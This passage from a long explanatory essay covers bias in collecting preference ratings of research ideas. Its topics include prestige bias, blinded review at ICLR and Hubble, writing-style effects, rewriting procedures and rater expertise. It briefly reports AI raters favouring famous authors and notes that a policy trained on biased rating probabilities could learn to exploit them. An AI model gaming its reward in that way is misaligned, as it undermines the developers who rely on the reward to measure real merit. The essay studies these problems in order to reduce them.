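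The difference between the two slopes is also hard to interpret, because authors choose when to post. Open papers came from higher-ranked universities, with an average world rank of 343 against 427 for the others. That gap alone wouldn't make the open slope steeper, but the slope could be steeper if famous groups posted only their strongest papers early while less-known groups posted everything. Because of such differences, Zhao and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound on the effect of reputation.

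Imperfect blinding, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 40% of reviewers know who wrote an open paper and 15% know who wrote a blind one. The comparison then captures only 25% of the effect of knowing, so a measured difference of 0.19 would imply a true one of 0.76. The measured 0.19 may therefore not be an upper bound.

In surveys at two other computer science conferences in 2021, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) found that more than a third of reviewers had searched online for a paper assigned to them. Coming across a preprint by chance was less common. At the larger conference, about 11% of researchers who were asked about a preprint from a top-10 institution had seen it outside reviewing, compared with 7% of those asked about other preprints.

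Earlier ICLR records give mixed evidence on whether preprints help famous authors. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) found that the best-known authors' papers were accepted more often if a preprint was online before or during review. Well-known authors' preprinted papers scored higher than similar authors' papers without such preprints when reviewers had little confidence in their assessments, but not clearly so when reviewers were confident. If less confident reviewers rely more on authors' names, outsiders may need blinding more than insiders do, whereas the earlier worked example assumed that outsiders give no prestige bonus. However, these results are correlations, and a later study of five years of ICLR, cited by Zhao and colleagues, estimated that early posting had only a small effect, similar for authors of high and low reputation.

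Unpublished ideas commissioned for a dataset largely avoid the preprint problem if they stay offline until rating ends, but raters may still recognise them from the text.

### How often reviewers guess the author

*Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) measured how well anonymity held at three software and programming-language conferences in 2016. The review form included questions about whether reviewers thought they could identify an author, who they thought it was and what had suggested it. Only the conference chairs could see the answers. A guess counted as correct if it named at least one author.

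| Conference | Reviews with a correct guess | Accuracy when reviewers guessed | Papers with at least one correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 10% | 72% | 25% |
| OOPSLA | 26% | 85% | 50% |
| PLDI | 19% | 74% | 44% |

Most reviewers did not name an author, although some may have suspected one and left the question blank. At PLDI, experts guessed in 34% of reviews and informed outsiders in 20%. Experts' guesses were usually no more accurate. At ASE, reviewers most often cited the topic as the basis for their guesses (75 responses), then references to the authors' earlier work, data or code (31), and having already read or reviewed a draft (21).

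Blinding can be useful even if it fails for a fifth of raters. In the worked example, a panel of 25 raters who saw the names chose the better idea 14% of the time. If only five of them recognise the famous institute and add the full 0.8 points, the average bonus falls to 0.16 and the panel chooses correctly 89% of the time. If 13 recognise it, the panel chooses correctly 62% of the time. Recognition tends to cluster on particular papers, as at PLDI, where 13% of papers attracted 40% of all guesses. A collector should therefore check the recognition rate for each idea as well as the overall rate.

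Language models may make it easier to guess who wrote a paper. In the study by Gloire and Mitra, a model's shortlist of about two candidates out of five included a paper's most senior author 54% of the time and its most junior author 52% of the time, compared with 40% for two candidates chosen at random. The model's advantage was modest, but it did not depend on the author being famous.

### Anonymous proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope

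Proposals to use the Hubble Space Telescope, like grant applications, describe work not yet done. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that men's proposals succeeded more often than women's in every round he studied. From 2001 to 2012, 23.5% of men's proposals and 18.6% of women's succeeded (Berkowitz, 2021, *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*).

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the selection, first made the lead scientist less prominent. According to its slides, it took their name off the front page, later replaced forenames with initials, and then listed the team alphabetically. Reid told Berkowitz that nothing changed. Two observers then sat in on the panels. Reid reports in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* that they found almost half of the discussions focused partly on the people involved.

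*Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* (Strolger and Natarajan, 2019) reports that the observers found no gender bias in the grades reviewers gave before meeting, and that bias appeared only after discussion. But Harvard Kennedy School summarises later research in which male reviewers rated women lower when they could see the applicants' details. Discussion may therefore not have been the only source of bias.

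In 2018 STScI hid the identities of everyone on a proposal's team, told applicants how to write anonymously, and put a "leveler" in each panel to steer discussion back to the science. In the first round, 12 of 138 proposals led by women succeeded (8.7%), compared with 28 of 351 led by men (8.0%). With one fewer success, the women's rate would also have been 8.0%. Men had higher success rates again in the next three rounds, according to *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), although Berkowitz reports that the overall gap shrank from about five percentage points to one.

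The figures for newcomers are more informative about prestige. Berkowitz reports that scientists who had never led a successful Hubble proposal accounted for about 5% of winning proposals in the decade before the change and 30% in the first three anonymous rounds. STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025) reports a similar share, with 41 first-time leaders among 136. This is a large and lasting change, but some of it may have come from more newcomers applying. Astronomers had told STScI beforehand that anonymity might encourage junior scientists to lead proposals. The levelers and writing rules were introduced at the same time as anonymity, so the results show the combined effect of all these changes.

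Hubble also used the two-stage review discussed in the previous section. After ranking the proposals, panels could read about the teams and flag any that were clearly unqualified. Most panels in the first round chose not to. For a preference dataset in which raters discuss their scores, as in the project by Baig and colleagues, the levelers may be the most useful part to copy, because a moderator could stop a pair of raters from speculating about whose idea they are reading.

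### Prestige bias in AI raters

Zhao and colleagues also tested AI reviewers, which let them change the author description while keeping the paper the same. They gave five recent Claude and GPT models the abstracts and introductions of 600 ICLR submissions. Each model rated each paper with no author description and with three different ones, ranging from "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" to a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

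Four of the five models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the famous author higher, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives average gaps of both 0.32 and 0.18 for what appears to be the same set-up. Claude Opus 5 added 0.5 points, which matters more than it would from a human reviewer because AI ratings cluster in the middle of the scale. Papers whose average human ratings differed by 3.7 points (2.7 versus 6.4) differed by at most 2.2 in any model's ratings, so Claude's 0.5 points was nearly a quarter of that difference or more.

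These descriptions are blunter than anything a rater would normally see. *Prestige over merit* used real affiliations. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, evaluated ten published papers with invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two little-known public universities. As a reviewer, it scored papers attributed to the little-known universities 0.6% lower and recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, compared with 6.7% for Harvard and Stanford. It was also more lenient towards papers with any author details than towards papers with none. Collectors should therefore not mix signed and unsigned ideas in the same batch.

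The audit cites work on nine models in which biases that seemed small in the final ratings reappeared in the probabilities the models gave to each possible rating. Developers sometimes use these probabilities as rewards, so checking only the final ratings could miss a bias that the policy then learns to exploit. The audit also argues that blinding is more reliable than telling a model to be fair, because instructions often have only superficial effects.

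Removing names may not be enough to blind a model either. GPT-4o-mini initially identified who wrote six of the ten papers, apparently because preprints or news coverage were in its training data. It could no longer do so after the researchers changed the titles and abstracts.

### A procedure for research ideas

The Hubble rules are a good starting point for redaction. STScI's *HST Anonymous Proposal Reviews* tells applicants to cite their own work in the third person, avoid claiming ownership of it, and leave out funding sources and acknowledgements. Applicants also can't reuse the abstract of an accepted proposal. They don't have to hide a distinctive method. Here is how a collector might apply these rules to an invented proposal:

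| Original | Redacted |
|---|---|
| We will extend our ten-year study of the root fungus R7 (Marlow et al., 2019, 2021, 2024). | Marlow et al. (2024) found that the root fungus R7 helped potted wheat survive drought. |
| Our institute's forty field stations will compare treated and untreated wheat. | The project will compare treated and untreated wheat at forty sites. |
| Dr Marlow's team has the skill to keep R7 alive in dry soil. | Clay pellets will keep R7 moist for three weeks after sowing. |
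| The Northgate Foundation supports this work. | (deleted) |

The redacted version keeps the reference the argument needs and drops two that mainly point to the authors. It also keeps the number of sites at forty, because changing it would change the experiment. The collector can instead tell raters to assume every project has access to forty sites. Only the author can supply the detail about clay pellets, which is another reason to commission anonymous proposals.

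Some soil scientists will still connect R7 with Marlow. Jones (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, tells Hubble's reviewers that the aim is to make the team's identity ambiguous and that complete anonymity isn't required. The collector therefore needs to find out who recognised the idea. Once a rater has submitted a final rating, the form could ask:

1. Do you think you know who wrote this idea, or which institution or AI system it came from? (No / I have a guess / I'm fairly sure)
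2. If so, who or what was it?
3. What suggested this? (Topic / references / wording / I had seen it before / I searched for it)

The explicit "No" separates raters who had no guess from those who skipped the question. Asking after every idea could encourage raters to look for clues in the next one, so the collector should ask at the end of a short batch. The collector could also ask only a random half of the raters, then check whether the two halves rate later batches differently.

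Wrong guesses matter too, because a rater who mistakenly attributes work to a famous institute may still rate it higher. PLDI accepted 7% of papers for which nobody guessed an author, 22% of those with a correct guess and 25% of those with only wrong guesses. These figures don't prove that the guesses helped. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers may associate good work with well-known researchers, in which case a high opinion of the paper led to the guess.

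For the same reason, a collector shouldn't automatically delete every rating that comes with a guess. That would remove more experts than outsiders, and possibly more favourable ratings than unfavourable ones. It is easier to justify excluding ratings from people who had already seen the idea or searched for it, because they had information the other raters lacked.

Suppose 25 raters score the fungus proposal. Five of them name Marlow's institute and give the proposal an average of 4.2, while the other 20 give it 3.6, for an overall average of 3.72. A rival proposal to breed deeper roots averages 3.65 among all 25 raters and also among the 20. The fungus proposal wins only if the five raters' scores are counted.

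The five may have been impressed by the institute, or they may know more about soil fungi. The collector can check how the fungus specialists among the other 20 rated the idea. If they also gave it about 4.2, expertise is a plausible explanation and the five ratings should stay. If they gave it about 3.6, prestige becomes more likely, though the five may have liked the idea and then guessed a famous source. With so few raters, it is safest to mark the pair as uncertain and have new raters judge it. If many raters name the same source, the collector should check the text for remaining clues before new raters see it.

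AI raters need a slightly different check. The collector can turn off web search and ask the model, in a separate session, who wrote the redacted idea. If it names the right source, the collector can reword the title and summary and ask again. To measure any remaining prestige bias, the collector can have the model rate the same sample of ideas with no source, with a famous source and with an obscure source, then compare its probabilities as well as its ratings. Only the ratings given without a source should go into the training data.

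## Experiments that change the writing and keep the idea

Raters who can't see an author's name can still be influenced by how well the author writes. A proposal from a well-staffed institute may be easier to follow than one a college lecturer drafted alone in her third language, even if the lecturer's idea is better. Researchers have measured how much such differences affect ratings, and some have tried to remove them before rating begins.

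### How much editing raises a rating

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, ran a randomised experiment on 30 economics papers by 22 PhD students in New Zealand. Only four of the students were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent six hours on each paper between them. One improved the structure and the other the sentences, mostly in the title, abstract and introduction. The students then checked that the edited version kept their meaning.

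Thirty economists each judged five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version, without knowing that anyone had edited them. A separate panel of 18 writing experts rated the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations better written, so the editing had worked. It also changed the economists' verdicts (the confidence intervals follow from the reported standard errors):

| Economists' judgement | Average for originals | Effect of editing | 95% confidence interval |
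|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, in standard deviations | −0.10 | +0.20 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference | 58.8% | +8.4 points | 3.2 to 13.7 |
| Chance that a good journal publishes it | 33.1% | +4.1 points | 0.2 to 7.9 |
| Chance of rejecting it without review | 47.7% | −5.1 points | −11.7 to 1.5 |

The 0.20 effect of editing is equivalent to a bonus of about 0.3 in the units of the worked example, because the noise that remains after adjustment for differences between papers and between economists is about two thirds as large as the total spread of ratings. This bonus is similar to the one estimated for a top-50 university at WSDM. If only the weaker of two ideas had it, a panel of 25 would choose the better idea about 76% of the time instead of 96%.

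The economists noticed little of the editing. They rated the writing of the edited papers only 0.20 standard deviations higher, a third of the improvement the writing experts saw. Only six of the 30 guessed that the study was about writing.

Badly written papers seemed to gain more from editing than well-written ones (0.29 against 0.12 standard deviations in overall quality), but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41). The economists typically spent under five minutes on a paper. Raters who study a proposal for an hour may be less influenced by how quickly its introduction gets to the point.

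Raters don't always prefer plain prose. Feld and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which J. Scott Armstrong altered the wording of the conclusions of four management papers, and readers rated the harder versions more favourably. Feld and colleagues' own experiment is larger and used whole papers, but anyone collecting preference data should still measure which style a given group of raters prefers.

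It is also unclear how much of the 0.20 is bias, because two explanations would produce the same ratings. Clear writing may have made ordinary papers look better than they were, or it may have helped economists see merit they would otherwise have missed.

### Favoured words in anonymous proposals

*Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) studied 6,794 proposals that US researchers sent to a Gates Foundation grant programme between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers from many fields scored the proposals without seeing applicants' names or conferring. Each reviewer read about 100 proposals per round and could give one gold rating and up to five silver ones. Women were about 15% less likely than men to receive a silver rating and 20% less likely to receive a gold. Their topics and publication records explained little of this gap.

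Kolev and colleagues then measured how much the use of each of the 500 most common words varied across ten topic areas. They classified words that appeared at similar rates in every area as broad, and words that belonged to particular topics as narrow. Women used narrow words more often and broad words less often than men did.

The team next predicted each proposal's score from its words alone. They used only men's proposals to estimate how each word related to scores, so reviewers' treatment of women could not influence the estimates. Adjusting for the predicted score cut the gap between men's and women's scores by more than half, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Narrow words accounted for most of the reduction.

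Reviewers favoured broad words, but applicants who used them had similar or slightly worse publication and grant records afterwards. Applicants whose text was harder to read did better on nearly every later measure, although reading difficulty had no clear link to reviewers' scores.

This comparison may understate how well the favoured words indicate quality, because it covered only proposals that had received funding or at least one high rating. A proposal that scored well despite unappealing wording probably had some other strength. Favoured wording could therefore look useless among high scorers even if it was related to quality in the full set. The applicants' later publications and grants may also have had little to do with the proposals.

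Word choice, too, is partly a matter of content. A plan to block one receptor in a mosquito's antenna uses narrower words than a plan to stop malaria because it describes narrower work. A rewriter that replaced the narrow words with broad ones would change the idea.

### Si and colleagues' procedure

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, wanted to compare ideas from researchers and from an AI system without letting the writing decide the result. They worked in five steps:

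1. They matched the topics. Each of 49 researchers chose one of seven topics in research on prompting language models, such as reducing factual errors, and wrote one idea. The AI system then supplied an idea on the same topic.
2. They gave everyone the same template. It had fields for a title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. The researchers and the AI system also received the same completed example.
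3. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style. Its instructions allowed it to edit wording, punctuation and layout, and to replace informal phrases, but to change nothing else.
4. The study's first author checked every human idea to make sure that the rewriting had kept its content.
5. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas blind. They wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each idea, and spent about half an hour on each. No expert reviewed an idea from their own institution.

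Reviewers gave the AI system's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Overall scores hardly differed, at 4.85 and 4.68. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang report that the human ideas scored higher on many measures once researchers had carried out both sets.

In a small test of the rewriting, expert judges who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But a small test can miss a real ability to tell them apart. If there had been 40 judgments, for example, a result of 50% would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 35% to 65%.

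The reviewers never saw the ideas in their original wording, so the study can't show how much the rewriting changed the ratings. It does show that the procedure is practical for about 150 ideas. It also shows that rewriting doesn't always hide poor thinking, since reviewers still complained that some AI ideas were vague about how to carry out the work.

### Clues that rewriting leaves

The rewriting instructions did not require equal lengths. Human ideas averaged 902 words and AI ideas 1,186. If that difference remained after the rewriting, and lengths roughly follow a bell curve, the AI idea would be longer in about four out of five mixed pairs. The judges apparently didn't use length as a cue, but a reward model trained on such pairs could.

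AI ideas can also differ in the kind of research they propose. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) had a language model restate the central idea of each of 11,683 published papers as a motivation and a method. They then gave nine AI models the titles and abstracts of related earlier papers and asked for a new idea in the same form. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also classified all the ideas by the gap they addressed and the type of method they used.

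About 12.1% of the human ideas connected separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the nine AI models. Methods that mainly combined or unified existing approaches made up 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas. Human ideas more often replaced one faulty part of a method or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had confused.

Suppose a rater sees equal numbers of human and AI ideas and relies on this difference alone, guessing "AI" whenever an idea proposes to connect things. The rater would be right between two thirds and three quarters of the time, depending on the model, even if every idea had the same format and tone.

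The human ideas may have had an advantage, because they came from finished papers whose authors already knew what had worked. Most of the researchers in the study by Si and colleagues thought of their ideas on the spot, so the contrast there may have been weaker. But other work has found similar habits in AI ideas. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that 78.4% of ideas from automated research systems combined elements of the papers the systems had been given, and that the experiment plans often followed generic templates. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that only 10.5% of AI ideas contained a research question absent from the papers they started from.

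A rewriter can't remove these clues without changing the ideas. A collector who mixes human and AI ideas can instead pair ideas that make the same kind of contribution, such as two that combine existing methods. Raters would then have less reason to favour one idea because it seems more human. The drawback, as with pairing institute ideas only with each other, is that the data would lack comparisons between different kinds of contribution.

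### Four ways to deal with style

Collectors can act on the raters, on the text or on the scores:

| Method | Helps raters understand a badly written idea | Can change the idea raters see |
|---|---|---|
| Telling raters to ignore style | No | No |
| Fixed template | Partly, by asking for missing details | Yes, if the idea doesn't suit the fields |
| Neutral rewriting | Yes | Yes |
| Style features in the preference regression | No | No, but it can subtract merit from the score |

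Telling raters to ignore style is easy, but none of the studies described here tested whether it works. Feld and colleagues argue that ignoring the writing is difficult. Their results support this: the economists recognised only a third of the improvement in writing, and people can't discount an influence they haven't noticed. Some raters might also overcorrect and mark down anything polished. To test the instruction, a collector could give it to a random half of the raters and show both halves a few ideas in plain and polished versions. If the instruction works, polish should affect ratings less in the half that received it.

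A fixed template evens out what authors include. A student who has never applied for a grant may not think to describe a fallback plan unless the template has a field for it. But a template's fields are designed for a certain kind of research. The template that Si and colleagues used asks for one example in which existing methods fail and another in which the new method succeeds. This suits a new prompting technique, but not a project to find out why wheat roots stop growing at a certain depth. Its author would have to invent a method to fill the fields, or leave them blank and look careless. Collectors can reduce this problem by making some fields optional and telling raters not to penalise blanks.

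Neutral rewriting also makes the sentences more uniform across proposals. Unlike an instruction to raters, it can make a confusing proposal clear enough to judge. The test by Gu and colleagues described earlier gives only weak evidence that such rewriting improves a reward model. Baig and colleagues suspected that their style rules limited which ideas would fit.

The fourth method leaves the text alone and estimates how much raters reward its style:

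r = merit + β·(style features)

Here r is the Bradley–Terry score. The style features are measurable properties of the text, such as its length or number of bullet points, and β is the credit raters give for each unit. The gap between two ideas becomes:

r_A − r_B = (merit_A − merit_B) + β·(style_A − style_B)

After fitting the model, the developer drops the style term and trains the policy on merit alone.

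Suppose the fungus proposal has 1,200 words and the root proposal has 900, and 60% of raters prefer the fungus proposal. The gap in r is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If β is 0.2 per hundred words, the extra 300 words account for 0.6. The merit gap is therefore −0.19, and the model predicts that 45% of raters would prefer the fungus proposal if both were the same length.

Estimating β is difficult. If each idea is written up only once, a long write-up could be popular because it is long or because the idea is good, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well. Developers therefore have to assume something extra, usually that ideas with longer write-ups are no better on average.

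When merit does vary with the style feature, the regression removes some of it:

estimated β = true β + average rise in merit per unit of the feature

Suppose raters add 0.2 to a proposal's score for each point of clarity, and clearer proposals also tend to have better ideas, by 0.3 per point, because people who have thought a plan through can explain it well. The regression estimates β as 0.5, the sum of the two effects. If the fungus proposal is one point clearer than the root proposal and its idea is 0.3 better, the adjustment subtracts 0.5 and scores the two as equal.

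The regression that Kolev and colleagues used carries the same risk. They wanted to explain a gap between men and women, but a developer who corrected ratings with their word scores would also remove any merit the words described. Features that an author can change without changing the plan, such as bullet points, are safer to correct for than technical vocabulary or equations.

Randomised rewriting gives a better estimate of β. A collector can show some raters the original version of an idea and others an edited version, as Feld and colleagues did, so that the merit is the same in both groups. In the example, the ratings would differ by 0.2 per point of clarity, and subtracting that effect would leave the real difference of 0.3. A few dozen ideas, each in two versions, might give a rough estimate that the developer can apply to the rest.

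If half the raters misunderstood the root proposal, subtracting a clarity bonus from the fungus proposal's score can't show how they would have rated the root proposal had they understood it, even if β is correct. Lightly rewriting the proposals before rating is therefore the better main method, and the regression can serve as a check on features the rewriter leaves alone, such as length.

### Clear writing as a sign of clear thinking

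One objection to all four methods is that good prose is evidence of a good idea. Someone who can't explain a plan may not have worked it out. Feld and colleagues add that writing is part of a paper's quality, since other people have to read it. This matters less for a research proposal in a preference dataset, because anyone who likes the idea can rewrite it. But the prose could still indicate how carefully the author thought.

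Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked at how this clue has changed. They analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024, and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify those probably written with a language model's help. They measured complexity by sentence and word length. Among preprints from 2023 onwards, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference if there were no signs of AI help, and a lower chance if there were.

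The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 ICLR 2024 submissions. It also appeared when Kusumegi and colleagues measured promotional language instead of complexity. A reward model that learned from older papers to favour elaborate prose would therefore tend to pick the wrong papers among those written with AI help.

This study measures a text's complexity, not whether it is easy to follow. It doesn't show that using a language model made complex papers worse, because authors with weak results may have relied on these tools more. Publication and review scores also depend on reviewers, who may have become suspicious of a certain style.

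Feld and colleagues compared versions of the same papers and found that easier writing raised ratings. Kusumegi and colleagues compared different papers, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Papers with more technical content may be better and also need longer words, yet each could still gain from a plainer introduction. This explanation would also fit the Gates Foundation proposals, in which more difficult text went with better later results. Researchers wrote those proposals before ChatGPT existed, when complex prose took more effort.

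The evidence suggests that prose is a weaker sign of the work behind it than it used to be. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, found that language models have narrowed the gap in vocabulary range between native and non-native English speakers. Someone collecting preference data on ideas from AI models, or from people who use them, therefore loses little information by making the prose uniform.

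A plan's content can still show how much thought went into it, however it is phrased. "Clay pellets will keep the fungus moist for three weeks" is more specific than "we will ensure that the fungus survives". A rewriter should keep that difference. Adding a plausible detail that the author left out gives a vague idea credit for thinking the author didn't do.

Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer rely on prose may turn to authors' reputations and institutions. Someone collecting preference data who normalizes style but leaves the names visible could therefore increase prestige bias.

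### Checking what the rewriter changed

Rewriting is riskiest for unusual ideas. A language model may replace an odd claim with the more familiar one that usually appears in similar sentences, or smooth away the point that made the idea worth testing. These invented examples show what can happen:

| Original | Rewritten | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughing wrecks the fungus. We bet that's why farm trials flop. | The project will test whether ploughing damages the fungus and causes farm trials to fail. | Keeps the idea and changes the tone |
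| We expect treated wheat to do worse in wet years, which would rule out the usual explanation. | The project will measure treated wheat under a range of rainfall conditions. | Loses the prediction and the reason for the test |
| We will kill the fungus and see if the wheat loses its drought tolerance. | The project will integrate fungal and genetic approaches to drought tolerance. | Replaces a specific test with a vague combination |

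The last example reflects the preference for combining things that Chen, Zhao and Cohan found in AI ideas. In their study, a language model had restated all the human ideas, yet few of them proposed connecting or combining things, so rewriting doesn't always introduce this preference. But nobody classified the same ideas before the rewriting, which may have changed how some of them were classified.

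Si and colleagues relied on one person to check the content. That person knew which text was the original, and it is easy to read a missing point back into a summary when the full version is at hand. The paper mentions this check only for human ideas. The rewriter probably also changed the wording of those ideas most, since the AI system's prose would already have been close to the target style.

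A blind comparison would be a stronger test. The collector takes a random sample of ideas and gives each one to three readers who know the field. Two read the original and the third reads the rewritten version, and none is told which version they have. Each reader writes down the research question, the method, the predicted result, the reason for expecting it and the main risk. Another person, who doesn't know which version each list came from, then counts the points where the lists differ.

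The original needs a second reader because two people can understand the same text differently. If two readers' lists of points from the same original differ on 10% of points, and lists from the original and the rewritten version differ on 25%, the rewriting accounts for about 15 percentage points. People who have read only the originals should sort the ideas into conventional and unusual, and the collector should calculate this figure separately for each group. If it is 5 points for conventional ideas and 30 for unusual ones, the rewriter is adding consensus bias to the dataset before anyone has rated it.

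Ratings alone can't show whether a rewrite kept the idea. If the fungus proposal scores lower after rewriting, the rewriter may have removed flattering prose or an important prediction. If the readers' lists still match, the change in style is the more likely explanation. If the prediction is missing, the collector should put it back and have new raters judge the corrected version. For human ideas, the author can approve the final text, as the students did for Feld and colleagues. When rewriting repeatedly removes the point of an idea, raters should see the original wording.

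## Studies that vary who judges

A collector who wants to reduce consensus bias may need different raters, because blinding and rewriting don't change what raters believe. Outsiders and junior researchers will help only if they don't share the field's habits and can still tell a good idea from a bad one.

### Distance from the topic and novelty

The experiment most like a preference dataset is in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). A US medical school offered prizes for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system, and the team recruited 142 of the school's researchers to rate 150 short proposals. About a third of the raters had published on these diseases, a third had only written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to the subject. Each rater scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals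 from 1 to 10, without seeing the authors' names.

A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured a rater's distance from a proposal by comparing these keywords with those of the rater's own papers. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal's distance varied from rater to rater but its novelty did not, so the team could estimate the two effects separately.

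Raters were harsher on proposals close to their own work. Scores were 0.86 points lower for the closest matches between rater and proposal than for the most distant ones (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.5). Proposals were assigned to raters at random, so differences in quality can't explain this gap. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that raters need expertise to see why a proposal might fail, but not to see its promise.

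This leniency cancels out if both ideas in a pair are equally far from the rater's work. But if one idea is at the 10th percentile of distance and the other at the 60th, the more distant idea would gain 0.43 points. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation of the noise in this experiment, and as large as the bonus estimated earlier for a top-50 university at WSDM. A collector can reduce this bias by pairing ideas that are about equally far from the rater's own work.

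The most novel proposals also scored lower. After adjustment for topic, the author's publication record and other features, the predicted score was 2.7 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel. Most of the fall came from the most novel fifth, and among the least novel proposals a little more novelty raised the score. This looks like consensus bias, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence on distance. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may have been less promising on average. The 689 ratings in this analysis cover at most 72 proposals, and without the adjustments the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03.

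Outsiders would reduce the penalty if novelty lowered their scores less than it lowered insiders' scores. Boudreau and colleagues found no significant difference, but their estimate is very imprecise. The most distant raters could have penalised the most novel proposals by anywhere from 2.5 points more than the closest raters did to 1.7 points less, and a 1.7-point reduction would remove over half of the penalty. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that outsiders reduce consensus bias, but it can't rule out a large reduction.

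Outsiders' scores were no more scattered than insiders'. The noise was an estimated 21% lower at the greatest distance (confidence interval from 54% lower to 12% higher), whereas the earlier worked example assumed that outsiders were twice as noisy. But low scatter doesn't make a rater accurate, since an outsider who gives every proposal a 6 has no scatter and provides no information. If outsiders are as noisy as insiders but notice only half of each difference in merit, they choose the better idea exactly as often as they would if they noticed the full difference with twice the noise. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't test whether outsiders missed some of the difference, because nobody knew the proposals' true merit.

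The choice of raters affected which proposals ranked highest. When the team ranked proposals using only the raters whose expertise was closest to each one, the proposals moved an average of 32 places from their positions in the full ranking. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by an average of about 50 places. Some of the 32-place shift must be noise, since the experts' ranking used fewer scores. All the raters were accomplished medical researchers, so the results may not apply to economists rating biology.

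### Favouritism and inside knowledge

Insiders may be both better informed and more biased, and a comparison of average scores mixes the two. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, separated them using almost 100,000 grant applications to the NIH. Her method relies on the fact that better information should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, whereas favouritism should help both. These invented funding rates show the difference:

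| Reviewers | Weak application funded | Strong application funded |
|---|---|---|
| Work in other areas | 15% | 25% |
| Work in the applicant's area, better informed | 10% | 30% |
| Work in the applicant's area, biased in its favour | 20% | 30% |
| Work in the applicant's area, both | 15% | 35% |

Among strong applications, better information and favouritism both raise the funding rate to 30%. Only the weak applications show which one is at work.

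Li therefore needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply for these large grants when the research is nearly finished, and publish it even if the NIH turns them down. She matched application titles to papers that the same applicant published too soon after the review for the grant to have influenced them, and counted those papers' citations.

Li treated an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so related applicants might have been better. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that such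 applicants were of similar quality.

In Li's 2013 draft, each additional permanent committee member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) reports that the published version puts the increase at 2.2%. Committees also judged related applicants, those whom at least one permanent member had cited, more accurately, with a link between quality and funding that was over 50% stronger. Li estimated that treating these applicants as unrelated would have lowered the quality of the research the NIH supported by 2–3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, so the two may be close to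 equal.

Li's study is the best evidence here that insiders know something outsiders don't, but it may overstate how useful that knowledge is for finding good ideas. Li measured quality mainly by citations, so part of the insiders' advantage may be that they can predict what their colleagues will cite. Li also told the American Economic Association that a field that looks like a club may discourage people from entering it. Her data could not show this effect, because people who stay out of a field don't apply for its grants.

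Insiders favoured work close to their own at the NIH but marked it down at the medical school. Differences in procedure may explain this. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them as a committee, while the medical school's raters worked alone and saw no names. Li's measure of relatedness also depended on whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, whereas Boudreau and colleagues compared the content of proposals with the rater's own work. If blinding and independent scoring explain the difference, a collector who uses both can benefit from insiders' knowledge with less favouritism, though no study described here has tested that directly.

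### Schools of thought

Insiders don't all share the same beliefs. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to judge whether a study is valid, not whether it is important or novel. They counted the co-authorship steps between each reviewer and the manuscript's authors. A reviewer who had written a paper with an author was one step away, and a co-author's co-author was two.

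Among first-round reviewers of the same manuscript, an author's past co-authors scored it 0.42 points higher on a four-point scale than reviewers at least three co-authorship links away. Across the dataset, scores were about 0.11 points higher for each link closer. The study has no independent measure of quality, so close reviewers may have been too generous or distant ones too harsh.

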